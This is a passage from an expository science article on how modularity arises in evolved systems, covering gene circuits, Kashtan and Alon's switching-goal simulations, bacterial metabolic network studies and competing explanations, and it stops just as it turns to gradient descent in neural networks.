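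Other circuits, which the researchers call emergent, contain a simple circuit for only one of the two patterns. In one example, a simple circuit with two connections produces lateral inhibition, and two more connections make lateral induction possible as well. The larger circuit contains none of the simple circuits for lateral induction, and it produces that pattern only when every connection is in place. In the simple circuits, lateral induction arises when a signal from a neighbouring cell removes the valley where a cell was resting, so the cell moves to another. In the emergent circuit, the cells instead follow a single moving valley, as some of the fly's nuclei do.

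An emergent circuit is only half indivisible, because one of its functions still has its own part. Jiménez and colleagues found that emergent circuits tolerate disturbances as well as hybrids do, so there is no obvious reason they would not evolve. But they listed the circuits exhaustively instead of evolving them, so their results show what is possible with two genes, not how often evolution produces each type. They also note that a hybrid and an emergent circuit can differ by very few connections. Since biologists' wiring diagrams are often incomplete, a circuit that seems to have two separate parts may be emergent.

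### A circuit that works as a unit

The fly embryo's segment polarity genes are a much better candidate for a module. The gap genes, which are active only briefly, pass their pattern to them through an intermediate set of genes. The segment polarity genes then maintain the boundaries between segments for the rest of development. In 2000, a group of biologists asked whether the known interactions among these genes were enough to keep the pattern stable. Their model included five of the genes and had 48 unknown constants, such as how fast each protein decays. Most of these constants could plausibly vary by a factor of a hundred or more.

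The model never worked with only the well-established interactions. The group then added two for which there was some experimental evidence: the gene *wingless* promotes its own activity, and a protein fragment represses the gene *engrailed*. They tried 240,000 random sets of constants, and 1,192 of them, or about one in 200, produced the right pattern. That is far more often than the one in 10^48 expected if each constant had worked over only a tenth of its range.

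The network could also work with imprecise inputs. When the starting pattern was blurred instead of sharp, about one random set in 5,000 still worked. The group concluded that evolution could probably replace the genes that feed into the network without disturbing what the network does. This nearly fits the definition of a module, since the network has an identifiable function and keeps performing it when its surroundings change. The evidence comes from a simplified model that worked only with two less certain connections included, but the group found the same robustness in other versions with additional genes and connections.

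The segment polarity network is not obviously divisible into smaller parts, however. *Wingless* in one cell keeps *engrailed* active in the next, and *engrailed* works through a third gene to keep *wingless* active in the first, so neither gene maintains the boundary alone. A biologist can treat the whole network as one part of the fly and still be unable to explain it one gene at a time. Whether a system is modular thus depends on scale, as it did with the rooms and cubicles of Simon's building.

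### Explaining a circuit without a list of parts

A circuit that is hard to divide into parts may still be understandable. Thompson pointed out that to design his tone detector on paper, an engineer would have had to consider every electrical interaction in the chip at once. Engineers avoid this by building circuits from parts that they can understand separately and by restricting how those parts affect each other. A genetic algorithm only has to test whether a design works, so it gains nothing from such restrictions. Thompson wasn't surprised that his circuit lacked modules. Simulated logic circuits that evolve towards a single fixed goal usually lack them too.

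Researchers eventually explained most of what these circuits do by studying how they behave over time as well as which parts they need. Ablation correctly identified the cells that the tone detector needed, but the circuit made little sense until the investigators knew what happened in the moments after each pulse. Removing gap genes from the model showed which genes each stretch of the embryo could do without, but researchers had to follow the concentrations over time to learn why boundaries stay still in one stretch and move in another.

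The main limitation of this approach, according to Verd and colleagues, is that it needs a working model of the whole system, which biologists rarely have. Researchers who study trained networks have an advantage here, because they know every weight and can run the network as often as they like. Their greater difficulty is size. The fly model has only four concentrations to follow in each nucleus, and the analysis of the two-gene circuits used just two cells, so the researchers could draw the landscapes and inspect them. Mechanisms can also overlap in a language model, but it has far too many neurons for anyone to do this. Verd and colleagues expect their approach to work for larger gene networks, partly because the number of attractors tends to grow slowly as genes are added, but they have demonstrated it with only four genes.

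## How changing goals with shared sub-goals produce modules

Alon suggested in 2003 that modules help when conditions change. He and Nadav Kashtan, then a doctoral student at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, tested the idea in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They ran a genetic algorithm whose goal changed every few generations, with each goal combining the same sub-goals in a different way. They called these modularly varying goals.

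### Logic circuits with a switching goal

The designs were logic circuits, in which every signal is either 0 or 1, built entirely from NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Combinations of NAND gates can compute any logical function, so using only this type of gate didn't limit what the circuits could do. Each circuit had four inputs (X, Y, Z and W) and one output. A string of bits recorded which signals fed each gate, so a mutation that flipped a bit could change a gate's input.

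The goals used a function called XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. One goal was:

G1 = (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

Under one goal, the circuit had to output 1 only when X differed from Y and Z differed from W. The other goal, G2, used OR instead of AND, so a difference in either pair was enough. The goals therefore share two sub-goals, X XOR Y and Z XOR W, and differ only in how they combine them.

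The algorithm started from random circuits. In each generation, it ran every circuit on all 16 possible inputs and scored it by the fraction of correct outputs. The goal stayed the same in 50 runs and switched between G1 and G2 every 20 generations in another 50. The two goals require different outputs for 8 of the 16 inputs, so a circuit that was perfect for one goal got only half the outputs right immediately after a switch.

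One might expect the switching to get in the way, but it helped:

| | Fixed goal | Switching goal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a perfect circuit | 36 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Generations needed | about 9,000 | about 1,400 |
| Qm (normalised modularity of the wiring) | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Usual number of gates | 10 | 11 |

The circuits were small and tangled under the fixed goal, but under the switching goal they had a module for each XOR and a third that combined the results. Rewiring just two connections turned a circuit for G1 into one for G2.

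One can reproduce these numbers by hand. An XOR takes four NAND gates, so the two XORs take eight and leave three gates to combine their outputs, P and Q. To compute P OR Q, one gate inverts P by receiving it at both inputs, a second gate inverts Q in the same way, and the last gate takes both results. Moving two wires, without changing either XOR, makes the circuit compute P AND Q instead. One input of the first inverter moves from P to Q, and one input of the second moves from Q to P. Both gates then compute P NAND Q, which the last gate inverts to give P AND Q.

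Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks that received an image from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The networks had to detect whether both sides contained an object or, after the goal switched, whether at least one did. Qm was 0.15 under a fixed goal and 0.35 under a switching goal. The effect is weaker than in the logic circuits, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on NAND gates.

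When Kashtan and Alon switched between unrelated random goals, no modules appeared. Modules that had evolved under changing goals decayed within tens of generations once the goal stopped changing, if selection favoured small circuits even slightly.

Change alone also did not produce modules in a later simulation of gene networks, described in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015). Hosts evolved against parasites, so the whole pattern of gene activity that selection favoured kept alternating. Modularity did not increase under any settings the researchers tried. It had increased in earlier gene-network studies where the target patterns shared some features. But the 2015 networks also did not become modular when only half of the genes were involved in the host-parasite interaction, so partly stable targets don't produce modules in every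 kind of network.

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* that switching goals sped up evolution more for harder problems. For logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal. If one goal takes 100 times as long to reach as another when goals are fixed, the speed-up from switching is about 25 times larger for the harder goal.

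### Why modular circuits keep winning

Each time the goal changes, the circuits that had been doing best score badly, and the lineages that recover first leave the most descendants. A circuit with separate XORs can reach a perfect score by rewiring two connections, while a tangled circuit may need many changes, and its lineage has only 20 generations to make them before the goal changes back.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, examined this recovery more closely. Some of their goals replaced an XOR with EQ, which outputs 1 when its inputs are equal. When the goal changed, circuits evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt as circuits evolved under switching goals, and needed about five times as many mutations. The researchers then looked at every circuit one mutation away from an evolved one. Some neighbours of the circuits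 evolved under switching goals scored well on goals from earlier in the run. A few positions in the bit string were responsible, because one mutation there could turn an XOR module into an EQ module.

Qm measures only wiring, and Béna and Goodman showed that separate wiring need not mean separate functions. Parter and colleagues also tested function, by mutating individual modules and measuring how much the outputs of the gates changed. By this test, the modules that evolved under switching goals were functional as well as structural. A mutation in one module had a median effect of 0.01 on the other modules, on a normalised scale, compared with 0.04 in circuits evolved under a fixed goal. The effect on the mutated module itself was slightly larger under switching goals, at 0.14 compared with 0.12.

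Draghi and Wagner (2008) address a common objection to explanations of this kind, that natural selection can't favour a design for its future benefits. They argue that selection accumulates information about the past, so whether it seems to anticipate the future depends on how well past environments predict later ones. Parter and colleagues tested this by starting populations with equal numbers of circuits from fixed and switching goals and giving them a goal that neither group had faced. A history of switching goals helped only when the new goal resembled the old ones. Descendants of the switching-goal circuits took over in about 75% of runs when the goal was a new combination of familiar sub-goals, and in about 70% when one of the sub-goals was new. When the goal was a random function, each group won about equally often.

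### An earlier proposal

Lipson, Pollack and Suh (2002), in *On the Origin of Modular Variation*, had already proposed that modularity arises in response to change. In their simulations, it increased with the logarithm of the rate of environmental change. The simulated organism was an eight-by-eight matrix that turned eight environmental conditions into eight traits. Each entry was −1, 0 or 1, and a zero meant that a condition had no effect on a trait. Lipson and his colleagues used the number of zeros as a sign of modularity. A third of the entries in a random matrix are zeros, but more accumulated when the environment changed quickly.

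Gardner and Zuidema, in *Is evolvability involved in the origin of modular variation?* (2003), pointed out a simpler reason for the zeros. The ideal value of every trait was either 1 or −1. A row with many zeros keeps its trait close to zero, so the trait is never very far from its ideal value, even when the environment changes. Zeros are therefore useful even if modularity has no benefit. They reran the simulation without mutation, so that no lineage could adapt, and the share of zeros still rose to about 35%. They also noted that each trait depended on its own row of the matrix, so the traits could adapt independently regardless of the number of zeros.

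The 2002 study thus anticipated the later result but didn't demonstrate it. The same objection doesn't apply to the logic circuits. Those that evolved under switching goals were larger than the others, so a general advantage of sparse designs can't explain their modules.

### A model with an exact solution

The circuit experiments show that switching goals can produce modules, but logic circuits are too complicated for a mathematical proof of why. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, replaced the circuit with a matrix A. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each row of A lists the weights for one output. A goal consists of one or more lists of inputs, together with the outputs that A should produce from them. The fitness of A is:

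F(A) = F₀ − ‖AV − U‖² − ε · Σ aᵢⱼ²

F₀ is the highest possible benefit. V contains the goal's inputs and U the desired outputs, so the second term is the total squared error. The last term is a penalty for large weights, the sum of the squared entries of A multiplied by ε. The number ε is small because getting the right output matters more than keeping the weights small. A matrix is modular if its non-zero entries all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, much like the large entries in Simon's table of heat flows.

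The model uses a single matrix, A, instead of a population. Each entry changes at a rate proportional to the slope of F, so fitness increases. Kashtan and colleagues proved that, under a fixed goal, the best matrix is generally not modular and A takes a time proportional to 1/ε to reach it. If the goal switches quickly between goals that share a modular solution and together determine A, the matrix settles on that solution in a time that doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

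The smallest example is a two-by-two matrix with top row (a, b) and bottom row (c, d). Suppose the goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). The matrix does this whenever a + b = 1 and c + d = 1. One solution is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each output copies the corresponding input. But if the penalty on a solution is the sum of its squared entries, the identity matrix has a penalty of 2, while a matrix whose entries are all 0.5 has a penalty of only 1. Selection for this goal alone therefore favours a matrix that mixes the two inputs.

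Now suppose the goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The conditions become a − b = 1 and c − d = −1, and the cheapest solution has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. Again, the squares add up to 1. Each of these cheap matrices fails completely at the other goal:

| Rows of the matrix | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ε |
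| (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | ε |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2ε |

A matrix that satisfies both goals must have a + b = 1 and a − b = 1, so a = 1 and b = 0. Likewise, c = 0 and d = 1. The identity matrix is therefore the only one that satisfies both goals, and its cost is twice that of the best matrix for either goal alone.

On a graph of b against a, the solutions for each goal form a straight line, and the two lines cross at the identity's values. Under a fixed goal, A moves quickly to the line and then slowly along it towards the point with the smallest penalty. Under switching goals, A moves towards one line and then the other, zigzagging to the point where they cross.

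According to the equations, the error shrinks at a rate of 2(2 + ε) under a fixed goal, but the matrix moves along the line at a rate of only 2ε. If ε is 0.01, these rates are 4.02 and 0.02. If the goals alternate very quickly, the matrix in effect climbs the average of the two fitness functions, and both rates are about 2. The slowest part of the process is then about 100 times faster.

This only partly explains the results with logic circuits. In the model, a matrix with a fixed goal soon gives almost the right outputs, and only the reduction in cost is slow, whereas the logic circuits with a fixed goal took thousands of generations to give the right outputs at all. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks the many plateaus and minor peaks on which an evolving circuit can get stuck, and they expect these would make switching goals even more of an advantage.

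The result in the small example also depends on squaring the entries in the cost. If the cost used their absolute sizes instead, the identity and the matrix of halves would have the same cost, and selection for a fixed goal would not favour the mixture. Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions with this and other cost functions, but the choice of function can evidently affect how strongly a fixed goal works against modules.

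Larger matrices show why the sub-goals matter. With three inputs and three outputs, most goals have no modular solution. If two goals are unrelated, their lines of solutions almost certainly don't meet in the larger space. A then stays near where the lines come closest, which is usually a poor solution to both. Occasionally, two goals share a solution that isn't modular, and A reaches it quickly too. Switching between goals therefore moves A towards a solution they share, and A becomes modular only if that solution is modular.

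In this model, the switching isn't strictly necessary, because a matrix could learn both goals at once and reach the same solution. A logic circuit with one output can't do this for G1 and G2, since they sometimes require opposite answers. In a variant of the model that is closer to the circuits, the two goals have slightly different modular solutions, so no single matrix satisfies both perfectly. The matrix still becomes modular, and then moves between the two solutions as the goal changes.

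### Modularity against optimality

In the two-by-two example, a modular matrix that works for both goals has a larger fitness penalty than a matrix specialized for either one. Kashtan and colleagues proved more generally that the best fitness under a fixed goal is higher than the fitness of the solution that emerges under switching. In one example with three inputs, the best matrix for a single goal has a penalty of 3.7ε, while the modular one has a penalty of 5ε. If the goal stops changing, a modular matrix slowly drifts towards the design with the smaller penalty and loses its modularity over a time of about 1/ε.

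The extra gate in the 2005 circuits seems to be needed for switching between goals, not for modularity itself. AND needs only two NAND gates, so an engineer could build G1 from two XOR modules and an AND module with ten gates in total, as few as the evolved circuits usually had under the fixed goal. The eleventh gate is there because OR needs three. The fixed-goal runs still produced mostly non-modular circuits, probably because, as Kashtan and colleagues note, such solutions far outnumber modular ones. Even a population that starts with a modular circuit soon loses it, because so many possible mutations connect one module to another that at least one almost always improves fitness.

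With other goals, modular circuits do need an extra gate. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009) used the goal (X EQ Y) AND (W EQ Z). The smallest circuit that computes it has 11 gates and isn't modular, while the modular circuits had 12. Each gate above ten lowered fitness by 0.05, from a starting value of 1 for a circuit with every answer right. Modules therefore evolved even though the extra gate lowered fitness.

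Circuits evolved under switching goals are also more fragile under mutation. Parter and colleagues found that random mutations were more likely to change what these circuits computed than what circuits evolved under a fixed goal computed. This fragility comes with their adaptability, because if one mutation can convert a circuit to a different goal, one mutation can also stop it from meeting its current goal.

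### How much depends on the choice of goals

The obvious criticism of these experiments is that the researchers built the modules into the goals by choosing the sub-goals and which inputs belonged together. All the goals in the main circuit experiments can be written as f(g(X, Y), h(Z, W)), where f, g and h can vary but X always goes with Y and Z always goes with W. Switching to a goal that needed X XOR Z would have made the existing modules much less useful. Kashtan and colleagues accept that the modules reflect the goals, and describe the modularity of evolved structures as an internal representation of modularity in the world. The argument that organisms became modular in this way therefore depends on whether natural environments also present them with the same sub-goals in new combinations.

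Kashtan and Alon gave bacterial chemotaxis, the process by which bacteria swim towards useful chemicals, as an example of how changing goals might share sub-goals. A bacterium has to detect the chemical, compare its concentration with what it was a moment earlier, and control the motors that drive its swimming. If a different nutrient becomes important, the bacterium needs a new detector, but the comparison and the motors can stay the same.

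Their other example was embryonic development. Cells throughout the body have to signal to each other and attach to their neighbours, but they do so in response to different signals in each tissue. The same genome therefore has to meet many combinations of similar sub-goals within a single lifetime. In the Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals*, Kashtan suggested that the sub-goals for a whole organism could be eating, avoiding being eaten and reproducing.

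Chemotaxis is the most convincing of these examples, because one can identify the parts of the task and which of them stay the same. "Eating" is much vaguer than XOR. It involves many genes that also do other things, so it is hard to tell whether a change in diet leaves the other sub-goals unchanged, as the experiments require. The examples make it plausible that sub-goals exist in nature, but they don't show how often environments recombine them.

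How often the goal changes also matters. If it changes too rarely, evolution has time to find the best non-modular design for each goal in turn, while if it changes too often, selection for any one goal has too little time to affect the design. Parter and colleagues report that the workable range spans several orders of magnitude in their simulations. In the matrix model, the longest workable gap between changes is the time needed to reach the optimum under a fixed goal, about 1/ε, so a weaker cost allows longer gaps.

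In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) evolved model gene networks towards three target patterns from a family of eight, all made from the same parts, and then checked which patterns the networks tended to produce. When the target switched very quickly or very slowly, the networks failed to capture what the three patterns had in common. Even with better timing, varying the target didn't necessarily help the networks produce the other five. They did better when the researchers also added noise to the targets or penalised connections.

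The simulated timescales are hard to translate into natural ones. Twenty generations can take less than a day in fast-growing bacteria and about 500 years in humans. The simulated genomes also mutate far more often than those of real bacteria. In the extinction study, for instance, each genome had a 70% chance of mutating in each generation. The same amount of adaptation would therefore usually take many more generations in nature, and the goal changes could be correspondingly further apart.

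The extinction study also shows that the environment doesn't have to change for modularity to increase. Kashtan and colleagues placed four populations of circuits in different localities, each with its own combination of XOR and EQ as a fixed goal, and let some circuits migrate between them. Without extinctions, each population specialised in its local goal, and Qm was 0.16. When the researchers wiped out one randomly chosen population every 100 generations and let migrants from the neighbouring localities replace it, Qm rose to 0.40. Extinctions made no difference when all four localities had the same goal.

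This happens because migrants can settle in an emptied locality without competing against local specialists. In runs without sexual recombination, where each circuit has a single line of ancestors, the researchers traced the survivors back through the localities. Their ancestors had successfully moved to a new locality about once every 260 generations with extinctions, and less than once every 10,000 generations without them. With extinctions, the surviving lineages therefore faced changing goals, even though the goal in each locality stayed the same. Modules evolved at extinction rates spanning a thousandfold range, and were most pronounced with an extinction about every 20 generations.

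This makes the timing requirement easier to meet, since local extinctions are common in nature. The theory still depends on shared sub-goals, which the researchers again built in. But it also predicts that organisms in a constant environment should gradually lose their modules, and biologists can check this without knowing what the sub-goals are. Bacteria that live permanently inside other cells would be a good test case.

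## Evidence from bacteria, and rival explanations of biological modularity

Some biological networks score about as high on Qm as the circuits that evolved under switching goals. Kashtan and Alon (2005) calculated a Qm of 0.54 for both the transcription network of the bacterium *E. coli* and the network of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and 0.58 for a network of signalling proteins in human cells.

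This is only weak evidence for the theory, because living things could have become modular in some other way. The scores also measure the modularity of a network's wiring, and its functions may be less modular. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* reports simulations of metabolism that linked each gene to the cell components whose production it affects. The resulting networks had a raw Q of only 0.235 for *E. coli* and 0.197 for yeast. All 10,000 randomly rewired versions of each network scored lower, so the modularity is weak but not due to chance.

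A better test is to check the theory's prediction that species in constant environments are less modular.

### Bacteria in constant and variable habitats

Parter, Kashtan and Alon made this comparison with 117 species in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007). A metabolic network maps the chemical reactions in a cell. Each node is a substance, and two substances are connected if a reaction turns one into the other. The researchers took the networks from KEGG, a public database, and removed substances such as water that take part in so many reactions that they would connect almost everything.

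They then sorted the species into six classes, ranked from the least variable habitat to the most variable:

| Class | Habitat | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate | Always with a host, often inside its cells | 35 |
| Specialised | One unusual setting, such as a hot vent on the sea floor | 5 |
| Aquatic | Fresh water or the sea | 4 |
| Facultative | Free-living, but often in a host | 42 |
| Multiple | Several very different habitats | 28 |
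| Terrestrial | Soil | 3 |

The ranking is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers checked it by looking at the share of each species' genes that regulate other genes, since an organism in a variable habitat should need more regulation. The share was higher in species ranked as having more variable habitats.

Modularity also increased with habitat variability. The correlation between a species' habitat rank and its Qm was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But bacteria in variable habitats also have larger metabolic networks, and size might affect Qm even after normalisation. When the researchers reduced every network to 60 nodes, the correlation was still 0.59. When they instead removed the effect of size statistically, it fell to 0.24, so habitat accounts for only about 6% of the variation in modularity that size leaves unexplained. The result also depends mostly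 on the contrast between the 35 obligate species and the 70 in the facultative and multiple classes, because the other three classes contain only 12 species in total.

Parter and colleagues also found that in species from variable habitats, a module usually corresponded to one metabolic function, such as making amino acids. In species from constant habitats, most modules mixed several functions.

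*Buchnera*, a close relative of *E. coli* that lives inside aphids, shows how a constant habitat might erode a module. *E. coli* has two separate pathways that convert the compound PRPP into AICAR. One helps make purines, which are building blocks of DNA, and the other helps make the amino acid histidine. *E. coli* can stop making histidine when its surroundings supply it, so it needs another source of AICAR for its purines. *Buchnera* supplies its host with amino acids and makes histidine all the time, so its purine pathway can rely on AICAR from the histidine pathway. The two pathways have partly merged and share many genes.

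The theory predicts this when a sub-goal stops varying. But this is a single case, and *Buchnera* may have lost the spare route by chance once nothing depended on it, rather than because selection favoured a design that needed fewer resources.

### The correlation disappears with newer data

The database that Parter and colleagues used was far from complete. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the comparison for 115 of the species, using the same habitat ranking but a newer list of metabolic reactions. With the newer list, the average network had 59% more substances and 69% more connections.

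Takemoto found a rank correlation of 0.31 between habitat and modularity with the older list, so his method could reproduce the original finding, though more weakly. With the newer list, the correlation was −0.03.

Takemoto offers a tentative explanation. The update changed the obligate species most, and their new reactions tended to involve substances that hadn't been in the network before. A pathway added this way can form its own module. In species from more variable habitats, more of the new connections ran between existing substances, which blurred the existing modules. Species with a larger share of such connections did tend to lose more modularity (a correlation of −0.56). If this is right, bacteria in variable habitats had looked more modular partly because their mapped networks lacked connections between modules.

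The newer maps are incomplete too. Takemoto compared 383 species by how they grow and found slightly lower modularity in those that need oxygen and in those that live at very high temperatures. Either condition could be confounded with habitat. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, since species with modular networks may simply be better at colonising new habitats, as Zhou and Nakhleh point out in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*. Shared ancestry could matter as well, since *Functional comparison of metabolic networks across species* finds that ancestry and environment almost always shape bacterial metabolism together. But Parter and colleagues had found little connection between how closely two species are related and how similar their modularity is, so ancestry is a less pressing worry than the others.

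Tests on other organisms haven't supported the correlation. Takemoto reports that Zhou and Nakhleh found no relationship between habitat variability and modularity in a larger set of species. *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions* found none in archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, although *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems* notes that archaea have a narrower range of habitats to compare. The latest direct test seems to be *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity* (2015), which studied flies and mammals and reached the conclusion in its title.

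One result on the other side comes from *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* (Samal, Wagner and Martin, 2011), which defines a module differently, as a set of reactions whose rates can only rise and fall in fixed proportion. By this measure, networks that have to sustain life in more chemical environments are more modular. This supports a link between versatility and modularity, but not necessarily the claim that goals must change from one generation to the next.

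The bacterial comparison, once the main evidence from nature for the theory of varying goals, now neither supports nor refutes it. The simulations produced modules only when successive goals shared sub-goals, and a habitat ranking doesn't show whether a soil bacterium faces familiar sub-goals in new combinations or many unrelated changes.

### Several patterns from one set of genes

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, object that varying goals can't explain modules in traits that face steady demands. Their example is the network of segment polarity genes, which maintains the boundaries between a fly's segments. These genes seem to do much the same job in a wide range of insects, so the demands on a fly's segments probably don't still vary in the required way. A burst of variation in the distant past is unlikely to be enough, because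 modules in the simulations decayed once the goal stopped changing.

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner propose instead that modules arise when an organism needs a new pattern of gene activity while keeping an old one. An animal has the same genes in every tissue but needs some of them to be active in one tissue and inactive in another.

They simulated 200 populations of networks, each network with ten genes that could be active or inactive. At each step, a gene was active only if the activating influences on it outweighed the repressing ones. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of activity. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce this pattern from one set of starting conditions and a second pattern from another. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had to switch.

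Modularity increased in most populations, and the modules tended to separate the five constant genes from the five that switched. Selection tends to remove connections between the two groups because they usually either disturb the genes that should stay constant or hold back those that should switch. When the two patterns required all ten genes to switch, modularity didn't increase, even though every population evolved networks that could produce both patterns.

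In one example, Qm rose from −0.1 to 0.7. On this version of the scale, 1 is the score of the most modular of 1,000 comparable random networks, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds. Mutation also kept the networks sparse, at two or three regulators per gene, which may have helped modularity increase.

Unlike in the logic circuits, modularity stayed at its new level for at least 10,000 more generations without any change in what selection favoured. Adding a third pattern produced more and smaller modules. The modules also made later evolution easier, since networks acquired a new pattern much faster if it combined parts of the old ones than if it was random.

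Embryonic development, one of Kashtan and Alon's examples of varying goals, fits this account better. Even a firm correlation between habitat and modularity in bacteria would not have shown which of the two theories is right because, as Espinosa-Soto and Wagner note, a microbe in a variable habitat also has to switch between patterns of gene activity without waiting for mutations.

### Swapping stretches of a sequence

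Besides inheriting genes, bacteria can acquire them from other bacteria through a process called horizontal gene transfer. Sun and Deem (2007), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals*, argue that modules arise when organisms exchange genetic material in this way and their environment keeps changing, even if the changes don't involve any shared sub-goals.

Their model consists of proteins of 120 amino acids. Each protein has a structure, which specifies which positions interact, and a sequence, which specifies the amino acid at each position. Its energy is:

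H = (1 / 2√D) · Σ σᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) · Δᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of positions. Δᵢⱼ is 1 if positions i and j interact and 0 if they don't, D is the number of interactions, and σᵢⱼ is a random number that depends on the amino acids sᵢ and sⱼ at those positions. Lower energy means higher fitness. The environment determines the values of σ, and whenever it changes, each value has a certain chance of being redrawn at random. D stays at 346, not counting the fixed links between neighbours in the chain, so a structure can become modular only by rearranging its interactions.

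The simulation had 300 structures, with 1,000 sequences for each. In every round, the sequences mutated, some pairs swapped blocks of ten amino acids, and the fitter half replaced the rest. The environment changed every 20 rounds in the main runs. After 10,000 such changes, the 5% of structures whose sequences had done best on average replaced the others, with a few mutations.

Sun and Deem measured modularity by counting the interactions that lay within any one of the protein's 12 blocks. In a random structure, about 22 of the 346 interactions did. The number grew only if the environment changed and the sequences also swapped blocks. When they started with 147 such interactions and kept the environment constant, the number fell.

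A block whose interactions are mostly internal can be useful in a new protein because those interactions are transferred intact. If many of its interactions are with other parts of the protein, its value depends on the sequence it came from. Sequences therefore adapt faster after each change when their structure has self-contained blocks, and selection favors such structures in the long run.

Modularity grew faster when the changes were more severe or more frequent, until they came more often than every five rounds and the sequences couldn't adapt in time. It never became complete, because mutations kept scattering the interactions. Even a structure that started with 316 interactions inside blocks ended up with fewer there.

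One could object that Sun and Deem built the modules into the swaps, since the blocks they counted were the blocks that moved, just as Kashtan and Alon built the sub-goals into their goals. Sun and Deem partly answer this with runs in which modularity still increased when the swapped stretch had a random length and starting point. But these swaps still moved neighbouring positions together, and that assumption is essential.

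There was also some evidence for the theory from real bacteria, but Takemoto's re-examination did not support it. The correlation between modularity and the amount of gene transfer was 0.41 with the older reaction data but 0.15 with the newer data, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Takemoto cautions that the method for identifying transferred genes detects only recent transfers, so older ones could still have affected modularity.

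### Modules that nothing selected

Modules may also arise without being useful. Solé and Valverde (2007), in *Spontaneous emergence of modularity in cellular networks*, argue that networks of interacting proteins become modular simply because genes duplicate and the connections between their proteins then change.

Suppose protein A binds to B, C and D. If its gene is duplicated, the copy at first binds to the same three partners, so a group of four proteins with three connections becomes a group of five with six, all within the group. Mutations later remove some of these connections and add others, but duplication keeps producing more groups of this kind. In Solé and Valverde's model, this was enough to make the network modular without selection for modules. Takemoto objects that their results were only qualitative, but he reports that his own growth model accounts quantitatively for the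 modularity of metabolic networks, again without changing goals.

*In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* found that protein networks are significantly more modular than rewired versions, but that their modules have little biological significance. Such modules would be much less useful for explaining a cell part by part. Similarly, near-copies of neurons raised the modularity score Q in Lange and colleagues' dropout experiments.

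Modules that come from duplication may sometimes have a function. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* divides yeast's transcription network into 18 modules, with a raw Q of 0.50. At the coarsest level, the groups correspond to broad functions such as metabolism, protein synthesis and the cell cycle. Selection can also act on what a network does without directly favouring modules. In the simulations of *Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways*, modules that each processed one signal emerged under constant selection as proteins were duplicated and lost. Whether they lasted depended largely on how often mutations created new connections.

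### Telling the explanations apart

A high modularity score (Q) can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict it. Finding related genes in the same module, as duplication would suggest, isn't enough either. The yeast modules are rich in both structurally related proteins and shared functions, but copies of a gene often keep similar functions, so we would expect both whatever the cause.

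A more informative test would remove one of the supposed causes and see what happens to modules. One could evolve the same microbe in constant and in changing conditions, with and without genetic exchange. If varying goals are responsible, modularity should increase when the conditions recombine familiar sub-goals, even without exchange. If Sun and Deem are right, it should increase only with exchange, but the changes in conditions could be unrelated to one another. If duplication is enough, neither changing conditions nor exchange should make much difference. Sun and Deem suggest a similar experiment with yeasts, some of which can reproduce either sexually or asexually. However, a network's wiring may change too slowly for a laboratory experiment.

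To test Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's account, researchers would need a different comparison, between the gene networks of related species with similar, stable environments. Species that have gained a new cell type or body part while keeping the old ones should have more modular networks. In 2010 Espinosa-Soto and Wagner doubted that such data would be available soon, but they cited an observation about arthropods, the group that includes insects and crustaceans. The genetic processes that form segments interact less with those that shape limbs in species whose segments look very different than in species whose segments are nearly alike. This fits their account, though it concerns only two processes and does not measure the modularity of the whole network.

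## What gradient descent does when tasks vary

The matrix in Kashtan and colleagues' model changed in whatever direction raised its fitness fastest, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. Their proof therefore applies to a trained network with a single layer of weights and alternating goals. Ordinary training differs from this model and from the evolving logic circuits in several ways, some of which weaken the case for modules.

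### Evolution and gradient descent compared

The logic circuits faced one goal at a time. Engineers who train a network on several tasks usually shuffle the examples together instead, so that each step lowers the average error on all the tasks. They do this to avoid catastrophic forgetting. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* explains that a network learns a new skill by changing weights that encoded the old ones, and so loses the old skills.

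Kashtan and colleagues' two-by-two example suggests that shuffling need not prevent modules. If the matrix learns to copy (1, 1) and (1, −1) at the same time, the squared errors for its top row (a, b) add up to:

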